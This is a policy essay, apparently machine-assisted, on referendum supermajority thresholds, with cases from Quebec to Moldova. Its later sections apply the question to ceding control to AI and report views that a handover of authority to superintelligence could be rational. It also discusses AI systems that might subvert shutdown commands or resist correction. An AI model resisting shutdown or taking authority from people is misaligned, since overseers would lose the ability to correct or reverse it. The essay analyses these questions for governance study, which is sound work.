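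An unstated threshold also makes it harder for people to know what their vote will do. Someone who wants more power for Quebec within Canada might vote yes, assuming that a 52% yes vote could not lead to independence. Someone else might stay at home for the same reason. If a number had been announced, they would at least know the risk. In Moldovanu and Rosar's model, a high threshold protects voters partly because everyone expects it to prevent an early exit. Voters are less able to rely on a threshold they don't know.

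Federal politicians have good tactical reasons not to name a figure. If they announced 50% plus one, they would give up their strongest ground for refusing to negotiate after a narrow vote. If they announced 60%, separatists could campaign against outsiders who count a Quebecer's yes as worth less than a no. A fixed number would also bind the federal government. With a 60% threshold, it would have to negotiate after a 60.1% vote even if it disliked the circumstances, and that commitment is what would make the number useful to voters.

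The Supreme Court left one check on a House of Commons that kept demanding a larger majority. In paragraph 103 the judges warned that a government which refuses to negotiate as the constitution requires may lose legitimacy abroad. Other countries would be more likely to recognise an independent Quebec if Ottawa had dismissed a 62% vote than if it had dismissed a 50.5% one. This probably makes Ottawa less likely to reject a large majority. But the check depends on the threat of an unlawful secession, so it would be a poor way to settle a disagreement over whether 54% is a clear majority.

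Much of the criticism of the Clarity Act mixes an objection to the size of the majority with an objection to the timing. Mathieu and Guénette think it fundamentally wrong to deny victory to the side that wins most of the votes in a fair referendum with high turnout. This objection would count against even a 55% threshold announced ten years ahead. The timing objection is that the Commons judges the majority after the vote, which would still be a problem if the Commons eventually accepted 50% plus one. Someone can therefore accept the timing objection and still want a supermajority for secession.

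A rule could combine a fixed threshold with a short list of exceptions, as in a bill that Craig Scott, a New Democratic Party member of parliament, proposed in 2013. The bill, which did not pass, would have required the federal government to negotiate after a simple majority if the question was clear and no irregularities had affected the outcome. The same bill could instead set a higher threshold, such as the 55% that Montenegro used for its independence vote. The Supreme Court's opinion seems to allow either threshold, because the judges left the meaning of a clear majority to political actors and did not say that they must wait for the result before defining it.

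The harder problem is who would choose the number. If Ottawa fixed it alone, Quebec would still object that the other side had written the rules, and Ottawa can make the same objection to Bill 99, which Quebec passed alone. The two governments would have to agree. They are most likely to do so when no referendum is in prospect and neither knows which number would help it, but that is also when they have the least reason to reopen the subject.

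### Alberta votes on whether to vote

On 19 October 2026 Alberta, a western province with most of Canada's oil, held its own vote on separation. The vote followed a legal dispute over a petition for an independence referendum. In December 2025 Justice Colin Feasby found that the petition did not meet a requirement in provincial law, because independence would conflict with constitutional rights, including the treaty rights of First Nations. The legislature then removed that requirement.

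In October, Albertans voted on whether to remain in Canada or move towards a binding referendum on leaving, not on independence itself. Preliminary results in BNN Bloomberg's *‘I will honour this mandate’* (2026) show that about 75% chose to remain and just under 25% chose the further referendum, so no plausible threshold would have changed the outcome.

A narrow majority the other way would have been hard to interpret. The Clarity Act requires a question to ask directly whether the province should leave, and someone could vote for a second referendum while intending to vote no in it. Even 60% support would therefore have been weak evidence that Albertans wanted to secede, and the judgment about a clear majority would have had to wait for the next vote. A "binding" referendum could not have taken Alberta out of Canada by itself either. The province could have bound its own government to seek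 independence, but under the Supreme Court's opinion, secession would still have required negotiations and a constitutional amendment.

Alberta shows a drawback of Moldovanu and Rosar's two-vote idea. Because a yes result in the first vote would have had no immediate effect, people could vote yes in protest. BNN Bloomberg reported that Jason Kenney, a former premier who opposes separation, told CTV News that only 6% to 8% of Albertans really wanted independence and that wider support came from people who wanted to send a message. His estimate may be too low, but the gap between it and the 25% result is a reason to reserve any demanding threshold for a vote on secession itself.

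The 75% vote to remain in Canada would have met the two-thirds standard that Nigel Farage once suggested for ending Britain's argument over Europe, but it did not settle the matter permanently. Premier Danielle Smith, who had urged Albertans to stay, promised not to call another referendum on separation while she is premier. Her promise does not bind the next premier, so a later government can call one, and the House of Commons would again have to decide what a clear majority means.

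## What happened elsewhere when a majority missed the bar or barely cleared it?

Canada has not yet had to judge a narrow vote for secession, because Quebec and Alberta both voted to stay. Elsewhere, some majorities have fallen short of a threshold known in advance, and others have won narrowly.

| Vote | Rule | Who set it | Yes vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish assembly, 1979 | Simple majority and a 40% approval quorum | UK Parliament, on a backbencher's amendment | 51.6%, about 33% of the electorate | Failed |
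| Secession of Nevis, 1998 | Two-thirds of the votes | The federal constitution of 1983 | 61.8% | Failed |
| Electoral reform in British Columbia, 2005 | 60% of the votes and a majority in 60% of districts | The provincial government and legislature | 57.7%, and 77 of 79 districts | Failed |
| Independence of Montenegro, 2006 | 55% of the votes and a 50% turnout quorum | Both sides, through an EU mediator | 55.5% on 86.5% turnout | Passed |
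| UK exit from the EU, 2016 | Simple majority, advisory in law | UK Parliament | 51.9% | Passed |
| EU membership as a constitutional goal in Moldova, 2024 | Simple majority and a one-third turnout quorum | Moldovan electoral law | 50.35% | Passed |

### Scotland's 40% rule

A Labour government planned the Scottish assembly. *A Kingdom on the Brink*, published by Queen Mary University of London, reports that one of Labour's own members of parliament, George Cunningham, a Scot who sat for a London constituency, proposed the amendment that added the approval quorum. Parliament adopted the amendment against the government's wishes.

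In Scotland's devolution referendum on 1 March 1979, yes won by just over 77,000 votes on a turnout of 63.8%, as Chidwick recounts in *Come Referendum Day*. But yes also needed the votes of 40% of the electorate, which at that turnout meant 62.7% of the votes cast. It fell about 270,000 votes short.

An approval quorum also makes the accuracy of the electoral register matter more, because the names of dead people on it raise the number of votes required. Under a simple majority, those names would have made no difference. Before the count, the government took some 90,000 entries off the total to allow for duplicates, the dead, prisoners and people still under 18, which lowered the target by about 36,000 votes.

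Missing the quorum did not cancel the assembly automatically, but the government had to put an order repealing the law before Parliament. The prime minister, James Callaghan, announced on 22 March that he would. The Scottish National Party, which insisted that "Scotland Said Yes", then joined the Conservatives in a vote of no confidence. Callaghan lost by one vote, the Conservatives won the election in May, and the new Parliament repealed the law in June.

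Everyone knew the rule before the vote, but supporters of the assembly had never agreed to it. Jim Sillars, a Scottish politician who favoured devolution, warned of growing bitterness because a simple majority had been enough in 1975, when Britain voted on staying in the Common Market. One pressure group took the complaint to the United Nations Commission on Human Rights. Chidwick calls these efforts half-hearted, however. Malcolm Rifkind, one of the few leading Conservatives to campaign for yes, thought devolutionists had wrongly believed that demand for an assembly was irresistible.

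Scotland voted again eighteen years later, in September 1997, and 74.3% supported a parliament on a turnout of 60.4%. These yes voters were about 45% of the electorate, enough to meet the 1979 quorum. On a second question, 63.5% voted to let the parliament vary income tax. They were about 38% of the electorate, which would have fallen short of the quorum, but in 1997 a simple majority was enough, and the parliament that opened in 1999 had the tax power.

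Option value gave little reason for a high threshold in 1979, because Westminster could have abolished an unpopular Scottish assembly by ordinary law. The far broader support for devolution when it eventually arrived therefore doesn't show that the quorum worked. The delay also had a drawback, since it left Scotland without a legislature of its own during eighteen years of Conservative government.

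### Nevis and British Columbia

Nevis is the smaller island in the Caribbean federation of St Kitts and Nevis, which became independent from Britain in 1983. Since then, the federal constitution has allowed Nevis to secede if two-thirds of the elected members of its assembly approve, followed by two-thirds of those voting in a referendum.

On 10 August 1998, Nevis voted by 2,427 to 1,498 to secede from St Kitts and Nevis, short of the two-thirds majority required. Secession would have passed if 190 no voters had switched. Turnout was about 58%, so yes voters made up only about 36% of the electorate and would also have missed the 40% quorum Scotland used in its 1979 devolution referendum.

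Nevis stayed in the federation. Its premier, Vance Amory, began preparing another attempt in 2003, but his party lost power in 2006 and the island has not voted on secession again. The threshold preserved option value, since it stopped a step that Nevis could not have reversed without the consent of St Kitts and left the islanders free to try later. They may not have tried again because they have become content with the federation, or because campaigners think two-thirds is out of reach.

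In 2004, a citizens' assembly of 160 randomly chosen British Columbia residents recommended replacing the province's first-past-the-post elections with the single transferable vote, in which people rank candidates in districts that elect several members. Premier Gordon Campbell's government, which had set up the assembly, required the reform to win 60% of the vote across the province and a majority in 60% of the districts. The reform won a majority in nearly all the districts but failed because it fell short of 60% across the province.

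Campbell promised a second vote on the same proposal under the same rule, and in 2009 only 39% voted yes. In 2018 the province held a third referendum, which asked about proportional representation in general and required only a simple majority. Support was again 39%.

A supermajority rule is supposed to block a majority that would disappear within four years. But the two votes differed somewhat, because by 2009 residents had seen maps of the proposed districts and both campaigns had public money. People might also have come to like the system if the province had adopted it in 2005, as Fernandez and Rodrik's argument about reforms suggests. A trial was possible because the legislature could have restored the old system if the new one proved unpopular. In 2018 the government promised a further vote after two elections if the reform passed.

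One of the three failed proposals returned and won easily, another returned and lost twice, and the third never came back to a vote. In Switzerland, too, several proposals that the cantons blocked passed later, while others did not. A missed threshold postpones a decision, and the later outcome seems to depend mostly on whether support grows. Reactions also varied. British Columbia fits Qvortrup and Trueblood's view that a missed threshold is manageable, but in Scotland a missed threshold helped bring down a government.

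### How Montenegro got its 55%

Montenegro and Serbia formed a loose state union in 2003, and its charter allowed either to hold a referendum on leaving once three years had passed. Montenegrin law at the time required only a simple majority and a 50% turnout quorum. Montenegro's government wanted independence, the main opposition parties wanted to keep the union, and the two sides could not agree on the rules for a vote.

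The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the compatibility of the existing legislation in Montenegro* (2005) found that the existing rule met international standards, but urged the two sides to negotiate a majority that both would accept and suggested that the European Union could help. It advised against simply requiring a higher share of the votes cast, because a fundamental change could then pass on a very low turnout. It preferred requiring support from a minimum share of the whole electorate.

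Javier Solana, the EU's foreign policy chief, appointed the Slovak diplomat Miroslav Lajčák to lead the talks. Lajčák proposed a threshold of 55% of the valid votes with a 50% turnout quorum. The Venice Commission had advised against this type of rule, although the turnout quorum partly met its concern. The two sides agreed on a framework in February 2006, and parliament made it law on 1 March.

Montenegro's 55% threshold was chosen for political reasons, not derived from how hard independence would be to undo. OSCE/ODIHR's *Republic of Montenegro Referendum on State-Status* (2006), the report of the international election observers, gives two reasons: Montenegrin parties agreed that independence needed more support than a simple majority, and a 55% threshold left the outcome open, which discouraged a boycott. Opponents who expect to lose under a simple majority may stay at home and deny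 that the vote counts. If they have a chance of winning, they have a reason to take part, and taking part makes it harder for them to reject the result later. This answers Schwartzberg's complaint about arbitrary numbers better than most theories do, but it justifies the number only for one vote at one time. If polls had put support for independence at 70%, a 55% threshold would not have prevented a boycott.

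Independence won 55.5% of the vote in Montenegro on 21 May, about 2,000 votes more than it needed. Yes voters made up just under 48% of the 484,718 people registered. That would have easily met a requirement for approval by 40% of registered voters but failed a 50% requirement, so whether Montenegro became a state depended on which of two reasonable kinds of rule applied.

A result between 50% and 55% would have been dangerous. If about 2,100 yes voters had switched sides, independence would have failed despite a lead of more than 41,000 votes. The union would have legally survived, but Montenegro's government would still have opposed it with the support of most voters. The prime minister, Milo Đukanović, had objected to the 55% rule and at first said he would declare independence on anything above 50%. The EU would then have had to abandon the rule it had brokered or reject the majority's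 choice. If he had obeyed the rule, both republics would have had to run a union that most Montenegrin voters had just rejected.

The 55% rule settled who would win in that case, but not how the country would be governed afterwards. Negotiators can reduce this danger by also agreeing what will follow a near miss, such as another vote on a fixed date or talks about a looser union.

The losing side contested the result. OSCE/ODIHR reports that unionist parties filed some 210 complaints and that the referendum commission dismissed them all on the casting vote of its independent chairman. Unionist commissioners refused to sign the minutes approving the final result, and unionist members of parliament stayed away when it declared independence on 3 June. Most of the complaints were about who was on the electoral register, not about the threshold. Agreement on the 55% threshold had removed one subject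 of dispute, but challenges to individual ballots can threaten a 2,000-vote margin over 55% as much as the same margin over 50%.

The resistance did not last. No one appealed the commission's decisions to the Constitutional Court before the deadline. The day after the vote, Solana had promised that the EU would "fully respect the result" (Taipei Times, 2006), and Serbia recognised Montenegro within two weeks of the declaration. The unionist parties kept contesting elections, and a coalition that included pro-Serbian parties took power in 2020 but did not reverse independence. The agreed rule may have helped end the resistance, but Serbia's recognition also meant that the unionists had no union to rejoin.

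### Narrow wins without a higher bar

The law behind Britain's 2016 referendum on EU membership set no threshold and did not specify what should follow the vote. While Parliament was debating the bill, the Scottish National Party proposed that leaving should require a majority in each of the United Kingdom's four nations. The Europe minister, David Lidington, replied that this made no sense because the vote was advisory. The government later promised voters that it would implement whatever they decided. That promise removed the main reason for not having a threshold, but Parliament did not revisit the question.

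After the 51.9% vote to leave the EU, people therefore quarrelled partly over rules they wished had existed. More than 4.1 million signed a petition for another referendum under a rule requiring 60% of the vote and 75% turnout, as Nadeau, Bélanger and Atikcan describe in an article on losers' consent. William Oliver Healey, who started the petition, supported Leave and had expected his side to lose. Scotland and Northern Ireland had voted to remain, and Qvortrup and Trueblood recall a court case over whether leaving also needed the consent of the devolved legislatures, which would have amounted to a double majority. The Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that their consent was not required.

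A 60% threshold would have stopped the UK from leaving the EU on a 51.9% vote, but it probably would not have prevented the quarrel. Leave would have lost despite winning more votes than Remain, and Nigel Farage had already said that a 52–48 defeat for Leave would be unfinished business. A threshold also would not have settled what leaving meant, because a larger Leave majority could have been just as divided over the terms. Hobolt (2020) found that neither Leavers nor Remainers thought any of the available outcomes adequately respected the vote.

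On 20 October 2024, Moldovans voted on whether to make EU membership a constitutional goal. Yes won by about 10,600 votes out of almost 1.5 million, so about 5,300 people changing sides would have defeated the amendment. A majority of those voting inside the country said no, but more than three-quarters of those voting abroad said yes. The amended preamble nevertheless refers to the "irreversibility" of Moldova's European course.

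The word overstates what the amendment does. Two-thirds of a later parliament could remove the amendment, and joining the EU still needs the consent of every member state. But the vote did make one lasting step easier, because parliament can now approve accession with a majority of its members, without another referendum.

A high threshold protects against bought yes votes but makes bought no votes more powerful. Before Moldova's vote, police said that more than 130,000 people had taken money from a network run by Ilan Shor, a fugitive businessman who opposed EU membership. Under a 55% threshold, each bought no would have cancelled more than one honest yes, and the amendment would have failed. In Montenegro, by contrast, a court convicted three people, including two pro-independence activists, of trying to bribe or coerce a voter to vote for independence or stay at home.

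The Constitutional Court confirmed the Moldovan result on 31 October. Opponents complained that voters abroad had overruled those at home, but the pro-EU president, Maia Sandu, won re-election in November with about 55%, and her party kept its parliamentary majority in September 2025 with 50.2% of the vote. Voters also had other reasons for their choices, so these elections are only indirect evidence of support for EU membership.

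### What makes losers accept a result?

Surveys show that the size of a majority affects how people judge the result. *Conditional Legitimacy* (2019) presented Norwegians with imaginary referendums on EU membership that varied in turnout, majority size and outcome. Arnesen, one of the study's four researchers, reports in *How turnout, majority size and outcome affect whether citizens think the result* (2019) that the share who thought the government should follow the result ranged from nearly everyone to only a quarter. People who disliked the outcome wanted a larger majority before they would accept it.

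In 2019 the Finnish municipality of Korsholm rejected a merger with the city of Vasa by 61.2% to 36.8%, on a turnout of 76.4%. Karv and Strandberg (2023) found in *Only losers use excuses* that eighteen months later, 40.2% of those who had voted for the merger did not regard that result as morally binding on politicians. That figure combines the 24.4% who thought a binding result required a majority of at least 70% and the 15.8% who thought no referendum result was ever binding.

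The losers may have wanted a higher threshold all along, or they may have come to want one because they lost. Karv and Strandberg surveyed people only after the vote, so they cannot tell which. Other work suggests that losing changes minds. Brummel (2020), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, followed voters through five referendums in Germany, Finland and the Netherlands, and found that losers' support for referendums fell in nearly every case.

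If people adjust their standards to the result, that is a strong reason to set the threshold before the vote. Karv and Strandberg suggest that agreed benchmarks could remove some of the conflict, but their survey does not test this because Korsholm had none. Arnesen says thresholds need a study of their own. These surveys also concern people who were outvoted, so they provide little evidence of how a majority reacts when it wins the vote but misses the threshold, as in Scotland, Nevis and British Columbia.

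Findings by Nadeau and colleagues suggest that rules matter to at least some losers. In a survey of 1,514 people a week after the Brexit vote, 57% of Remain voters who thought the government should accept the result were satisfied with democracy, compared with 37% of those who wanted a second referendum and 52% of Leave voters. The Remain voters who accepted the result were better informed about the EU, but they also had milder views and had decided later how to vote. Some may have accepted the result because they minded it less, not because they thought the procedure was fair.

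The six referendums weakly suggest that people are more likely to accept a result when both sides agreed on the threshold beforehand. The thresholds in Nevis and Montenegro have the best claim to such agreement, and neither led to a lasting refusal to accept the outcome. The Scottish quorum, which one side imposed, left a grievance. But British Columbia's government set its threshold without a deal between the two camps, and the aftermath was calm. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of agreement from the other differences between them. Fewer than 4,000 people voted in Nevis and more than 33 million in Britain, and the subjects ranged from a voting system to the creation of a state. Governments also choose when to hold referendums and what threshold to set, often with the polls in mind, so even many more cases would not provide a fair test.

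Renwick, a political scientist at University College London, advised the Scottish Parliament on the idea that independence should require the "settled will" of the people. In *Legal mechanism for any independence referendum inquiry*, he says this could mean that a majority is stable, or that even opponents recognise the decision as the will of the whole people. The distinction helps explain why the cases are so hard to compare. He argues that a very slender majority can be stable on a polarised question. Moldova's has been so far, while British Columbia's larger one was not. Requiring opponents to be reconciled first could unfairly favour the status quo and provoke serious dissent.

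Renwick therefore recommends a simple majority, but with some proof that it lasts, perhaps through two referendums. British Columbia is a rough example. If the 57.7% vote in 2005 had passed the first stage and the 2009 vote had been the second, the reform would still have failed, but because a majority of voters rejected it rather than because it missed a 60% threshold.

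## What public consent have people asked for before control is ceded to AI?

No country has voted on **ceding control to AI**, which means irrevocably giving AI systems authority over public decisions. But since 2025, campaigners and AI companies have published conditions for doing so, or for building AI that might make it unavoidable. Some of them want the public to agree first but, like the Canadian judges who asked for a "clear majority", have not named a percentage.

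### "Strong public buy-in"

The best-known demand comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that people can build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

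The first signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The statement's website has an undated count of 71,390 signatures. A list of the Future of Life Institute's open letters, from March 2026 or later, shows 134,015, which appears to be more recent.

The prohibition would end only if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public supported it, so the public could keep the prohibition in force even after scientists agreed. Not all the signatories describe the statement that way. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls the statement simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures, which covers only the first condition. Bengio wants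 the public to have a much stronger say, which could mean anything from consultation to a veto.

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, treats the lack of consent as a wrong in itself. He objects that companies are racing to build AI designed to replace people, and that "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." His objection would hold even if the companies had good reason to expect superintelligence to benefit everyone, because they would still be making a permanent choice for people who had no chance to refuse. *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Torres, 2026) similarly criticizes companies that deploy dangerous technology without the people's consent.

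Consumers and legislatures usually decide what to do about a new product after it appears, which works only while people can still regulate or withdraw it. An AI company could reply that nobody held a referendum on the car or the internet either. But Aguirre argues in *Control Inversion* that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than grant it to the people who built them. If he is right, building them is the last decision that people control, so consent has to come first. Otherwise, people could build such a system and decide separately how much authority to give it.

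### What the polls measured

Aguirre added that his institute had asked humanity, and that humanity found the companies' plans unacceptable. His claim was based on the institute's poll of 2,000 adults in the United States. The poll ran online from 29 September to 5 October 2025 and had a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

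Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that greatly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, such as inventing new technologies and planning military campaigns. They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. The pollsters then grouped respondents by how they thought such AI should be developed.

| Position on superhuman AI | Share of US adults |
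|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| Classed as ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 16% |

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) adds the first two rows together and calls the resulting 64% a strong consensus. Both groups oppose development under present conditions, but they would disagree if scientists ever confirmed that superhuman AI was safe, which is when public buy-in would become decisive. If everyone in the second row then approved, they and the people already in favour would make up 50% of adults, or 66% with the whole ambiguous group included. The poll is therefore consistent with the second condition being met or not, depending on what "strong" means.

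Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have reached that figure by subtracting the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible, which counts people who were unsure or content with normal business development as opponents of a race.

The poll question closest to the subject of ceding control was about particular risks. About 65% of respondents thought the replacement of human decision-making was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. That share was 75% among people who scored well on a quiz about what AI can already do and 49% among those who scored badly. However, respondents were rating a risk, not voting on a proposal to give an AI system a particular kind of authority.

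The answers also don't show much demand for a vote. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, the most popular choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth. Many Americans who distrust the companies may want experts or officials to decide on the public's behalf. The survey is more than a year old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

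### Consent once, or control throughout?

People could give public buy-in on a single day. Other documents call for human control to continue afterwards, and the two demands conflict if a majority wants to give control away.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) makes strong public buy-in a condition for superintelligence. It also calls human control "non-negotiable" and requires that people be able to override AI systems and shut powerful ones down. The Future of Life Institute and dozens of other organisations have endorsed it, including the American Federation of Teachers and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI* reproduces the text.

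The declaration lets humans choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Because it also requires an off switch, it seems to allow only delegation that people can reverse. On that reading, a public vote could permit a controllable superintelligence, but no majority could give it permanent authority, just as no majority can amend certain clauses of Germany's constitution. A shorter pledge, Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements but doesn't specify the public's role in them.

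In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the values and behaviour it wants its AI model, Claude, to have. The company expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in them grows, but it regards giving them high-stakes power that people cannot revoke as a substantially further step. Anthropic wrote that such decisions warrant extreme caution and that it wants to avoid making them now wherever possible. It also warned that people might make them by accident.

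The constitution sets no majority for such a decision and does not settle who could make it later. Anthropic objects to making it "now", which leaves open a later decision that the declaration seems to rule out. But the constitution's tests for whether power is legitimate include whether the process of gaining it is widely recognised as fair, and whether elections, courts or a free press can still check it. A referendum might pass the first test, but irrevocable power would have trouble passing the second however many people had voted for it, because these checks are weak if they cannot take power away.

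### The dispute of November 2026

These documents try to prevent or postpone what people who work on AI call a "handover", in which humanity survives but lets AI direct its future. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people in San Francisco consider this one of the better outcomes, and asks what part the consent of most of humanity would play. She calls *AI 2040* the most concrete account of a handover. That plan, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, would first delay superintelligence until 2040.

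Teslo also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, once "we" have determined to our own satisfaction that it is fully aligned, meaning that it has the goals we want it to have. His condition resembles the scientific half of the Future of Life Institute's statement but has no equivalent of the public half, unless "our own satisfaction" includes that of people outside the field. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish full alignment.

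Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks that much of the AI industry already expects machines to take over the running of companies and governments. In a Harvard lecture on 22 October, he called this a "silent consensus" and said people share it because they think the takeover is inevitable, not because they think it is good. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he despises this consensus. To argue that the takeover is not inevitable, he pointed out that AI had caused far less joblessness than believers in the consensus would have predicted five or ten years ago. He conceded that he could be wrong, and that if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned. He published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus*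 (Ball, 2026), on OpenAI's website on 18 November, with a note that the views were his own.

A week later, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. By her account, they reason that people should drive less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Similarly, they think that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone else, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

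The analogy with driverless cars is persuasive when people agree on what counts as a better result, and nearly everyone wants fewer road deaths. But public decisions are often about which results to aim for, and being better at reaching a goal doesn't give an AI system the right to choose it. A city that allows driverless cars can also ban them again, so the example doesn't show that people should ever give up the power to reverse the decision.

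Mills also collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

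Rival executives had already argued against handing control to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. In September, Altman had told the UN Security Council that powerful AI should stay under human control and international oversight.

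Amodei replied on the day of the Axios report. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and argued that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Axios stood by its report. Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern, which he opposes, and letting it complete a particular task, such as designing a cancer drug, which he often favours (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

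The report and the denial can both be true, because Mills's main claim was about some of Amodei's employees and Amodei was describing his own view. Amodei, Altman and Wang have all taken the same public position on who should govern.

His distinction is harder to apply to the combined effect of many delegations. Each delegation to AI might be sensible and reversible on its own, while together they leave nobody able to run a hospital system or a power grid without AI. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science. Control could pass to AI this way without voters ever having a proposal to accept or reject.

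"Legitimate democratic processes" could also refer to either a single democratic decision or continuing democratic control. A referendum in which most people voted for permanent rule by AI would fit the first meaning but not the second, because voters would have given up the power to overrule the AI. Amodei's comparison with autocracy, which he rejects even where it would be more efficient, suggests that he means continuing control. He did not propose a vote or a majority.

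### Who has asked for a vote?

Altman, Wang and Ball want people to stay in charge. Alexander's proposal, as Teslo presents it, involves neither a vote nor continuing human control. The Future of Life Institute requires the public's agreement but has not specified that it must come through a referendum.

In a February 2026 *Crossed Wires* column for Daily Maverick, Steven Boykey Sidley, a professor at the University of Johannesburg, argues that if a system shapes the lives of billions of people, the public has a legitimate claim on how it is governed. He compares the leaders of AI companies to monarchs and concludes that democracies need to put the matter to a vote, though he admits, "I have no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper."

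A limited search found only one proposal for a world referendum that states a threshold, and it is a thought experiment. In *Should we build ASI*, experts know how to build superintelligence and give it a 90% chance of producing a utopia and a 10% chance of killing everyone. They hold a global vote and will build it only if "the majority of people vote yes". That could mean more than half of those who vote or more than half of all people. If 60% of all people voted, the first reading would require just over 50% of the votes cast and the second just over 83%.

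### Gene editing and "broad societal consensus"

Scientists had already proposed a pair of conditions much like the Future of Life Institute's. In December 2015, national academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington on human gene editing. The organising committee concluded that using heritable edits to eggs, sperm or embryos in patients would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The committee did not define that consensus or appoint anyone to decide whether it existed.

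The second condition soon weakened. In a 2017 report, the US National Academies accepted that trials might go ahead under strict criteria, and asked for continuing public participation instead of consensus. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. The organisers of a second summit, held in Hong Kong that week, condemned his work as irresponsible. But they also called for a path towards clinical trials, and their new criteria included attention to effects on society but did not include societal consensus.

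In 2019 Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and other scientists and ethicists tried to restore the condition by proposing a temporary moratorium, after which a country could proceed only if it had found a broad consensus among its own people. The next year an international commission asked only for extensive public dialogue before a country decided.

The condition may have encouraged caution, and the organisers of a third summit in 2023 still considered heritable editing unacceptable. But it gave nobody the power to stop He. A Chinese court jailed him for three years for practising medicine illegally, a charge that did not depend on whether society had reached a consensus.

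Likewise, nobody has defined "strong public buy-in", and nobody has the job of certifying it. Ignoring it could have much greater consequences than He Jiankui's experiment, which made a permanent choice for a few children but left governments able to tighten their laws afterwards. If a company built a superintelligence that people could not control, governments might no longer have the power to respond.

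## What threshold would ceding control to AI require?

An ordinary majority is enough for a legislature to let an AI system process tax claims, because another ordinary majority can reverse the decision. Democracies already delegate to central banks, regulators and courts on similar terms. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives an example from Wisconsin, whose supreme court in 2016 let judges use COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts who will reoffend. Judges must receive warnings about the program's limitations, and it can inform a sentence but not determine one.

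A later majority can correct a revocable grant of control to AI, but not a permanent one. The arguments for supermajorities come from work on constitutions, secession and Brexit that did not apply them to AI. The applications and calculations below extend that work to a case that fits some of its assumptions poorly.

### What makes a grant revocable in practice?

A law can call a grant of power to an AI system revocable even if nobody could revoke it in practice. To take the power back, people need an opportunity to decide, a way to carry out the decision, and enough understanding to judge how the system has performed.

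If an AI system's control has an expiry date, it ends unless parliament renews it, so deadlock returns power to people instead of leaving the system in charge. Roman dictators had a six-month limit, and in 458 BC the dictator Cincinnatus ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost points out that this worked because a dictator lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he refused.

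*AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if the first project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work) became powerful enough to act as a world government. It favours an interim arrangement that member countries must renegotiate after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. It gives another reason for a time limit, which is that people will understand the problem better by then.

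A shutdown mechanism must work against a system that may be able to defeat it. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Senator Sanders's office, describes a US bill under which an agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Rost doubts that anyone yet knows how to guarantee this for a system far more capable than its overseers. Developers could try to make the system want to accept correction, which would require solving the alignment problem, or make it unable to resist, which nobody has demonstrated at that level of ability. Rost also allows that a very capable system might decide on its own to accept correction, because human trust would help it govern.

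A reliable off switch is useless if hospitals and power stations cannot run without the AI system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts that firms and workers will stop investing in human skills once they think AI will soon do the work. A government could test whether it still has an alternative by running each service without AI for a few days a year. If a service fails the test, the grant of control is already close to irrevocable, even if the law allows it to be revoked.

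People must also be able to tell whether the system is doing well. Voters can see within a year or two whether tax refunds arrive on time, but a five-year grant of control would come up for renewal before they could judge a forty-year energy plan.

### Why the checks may fail together

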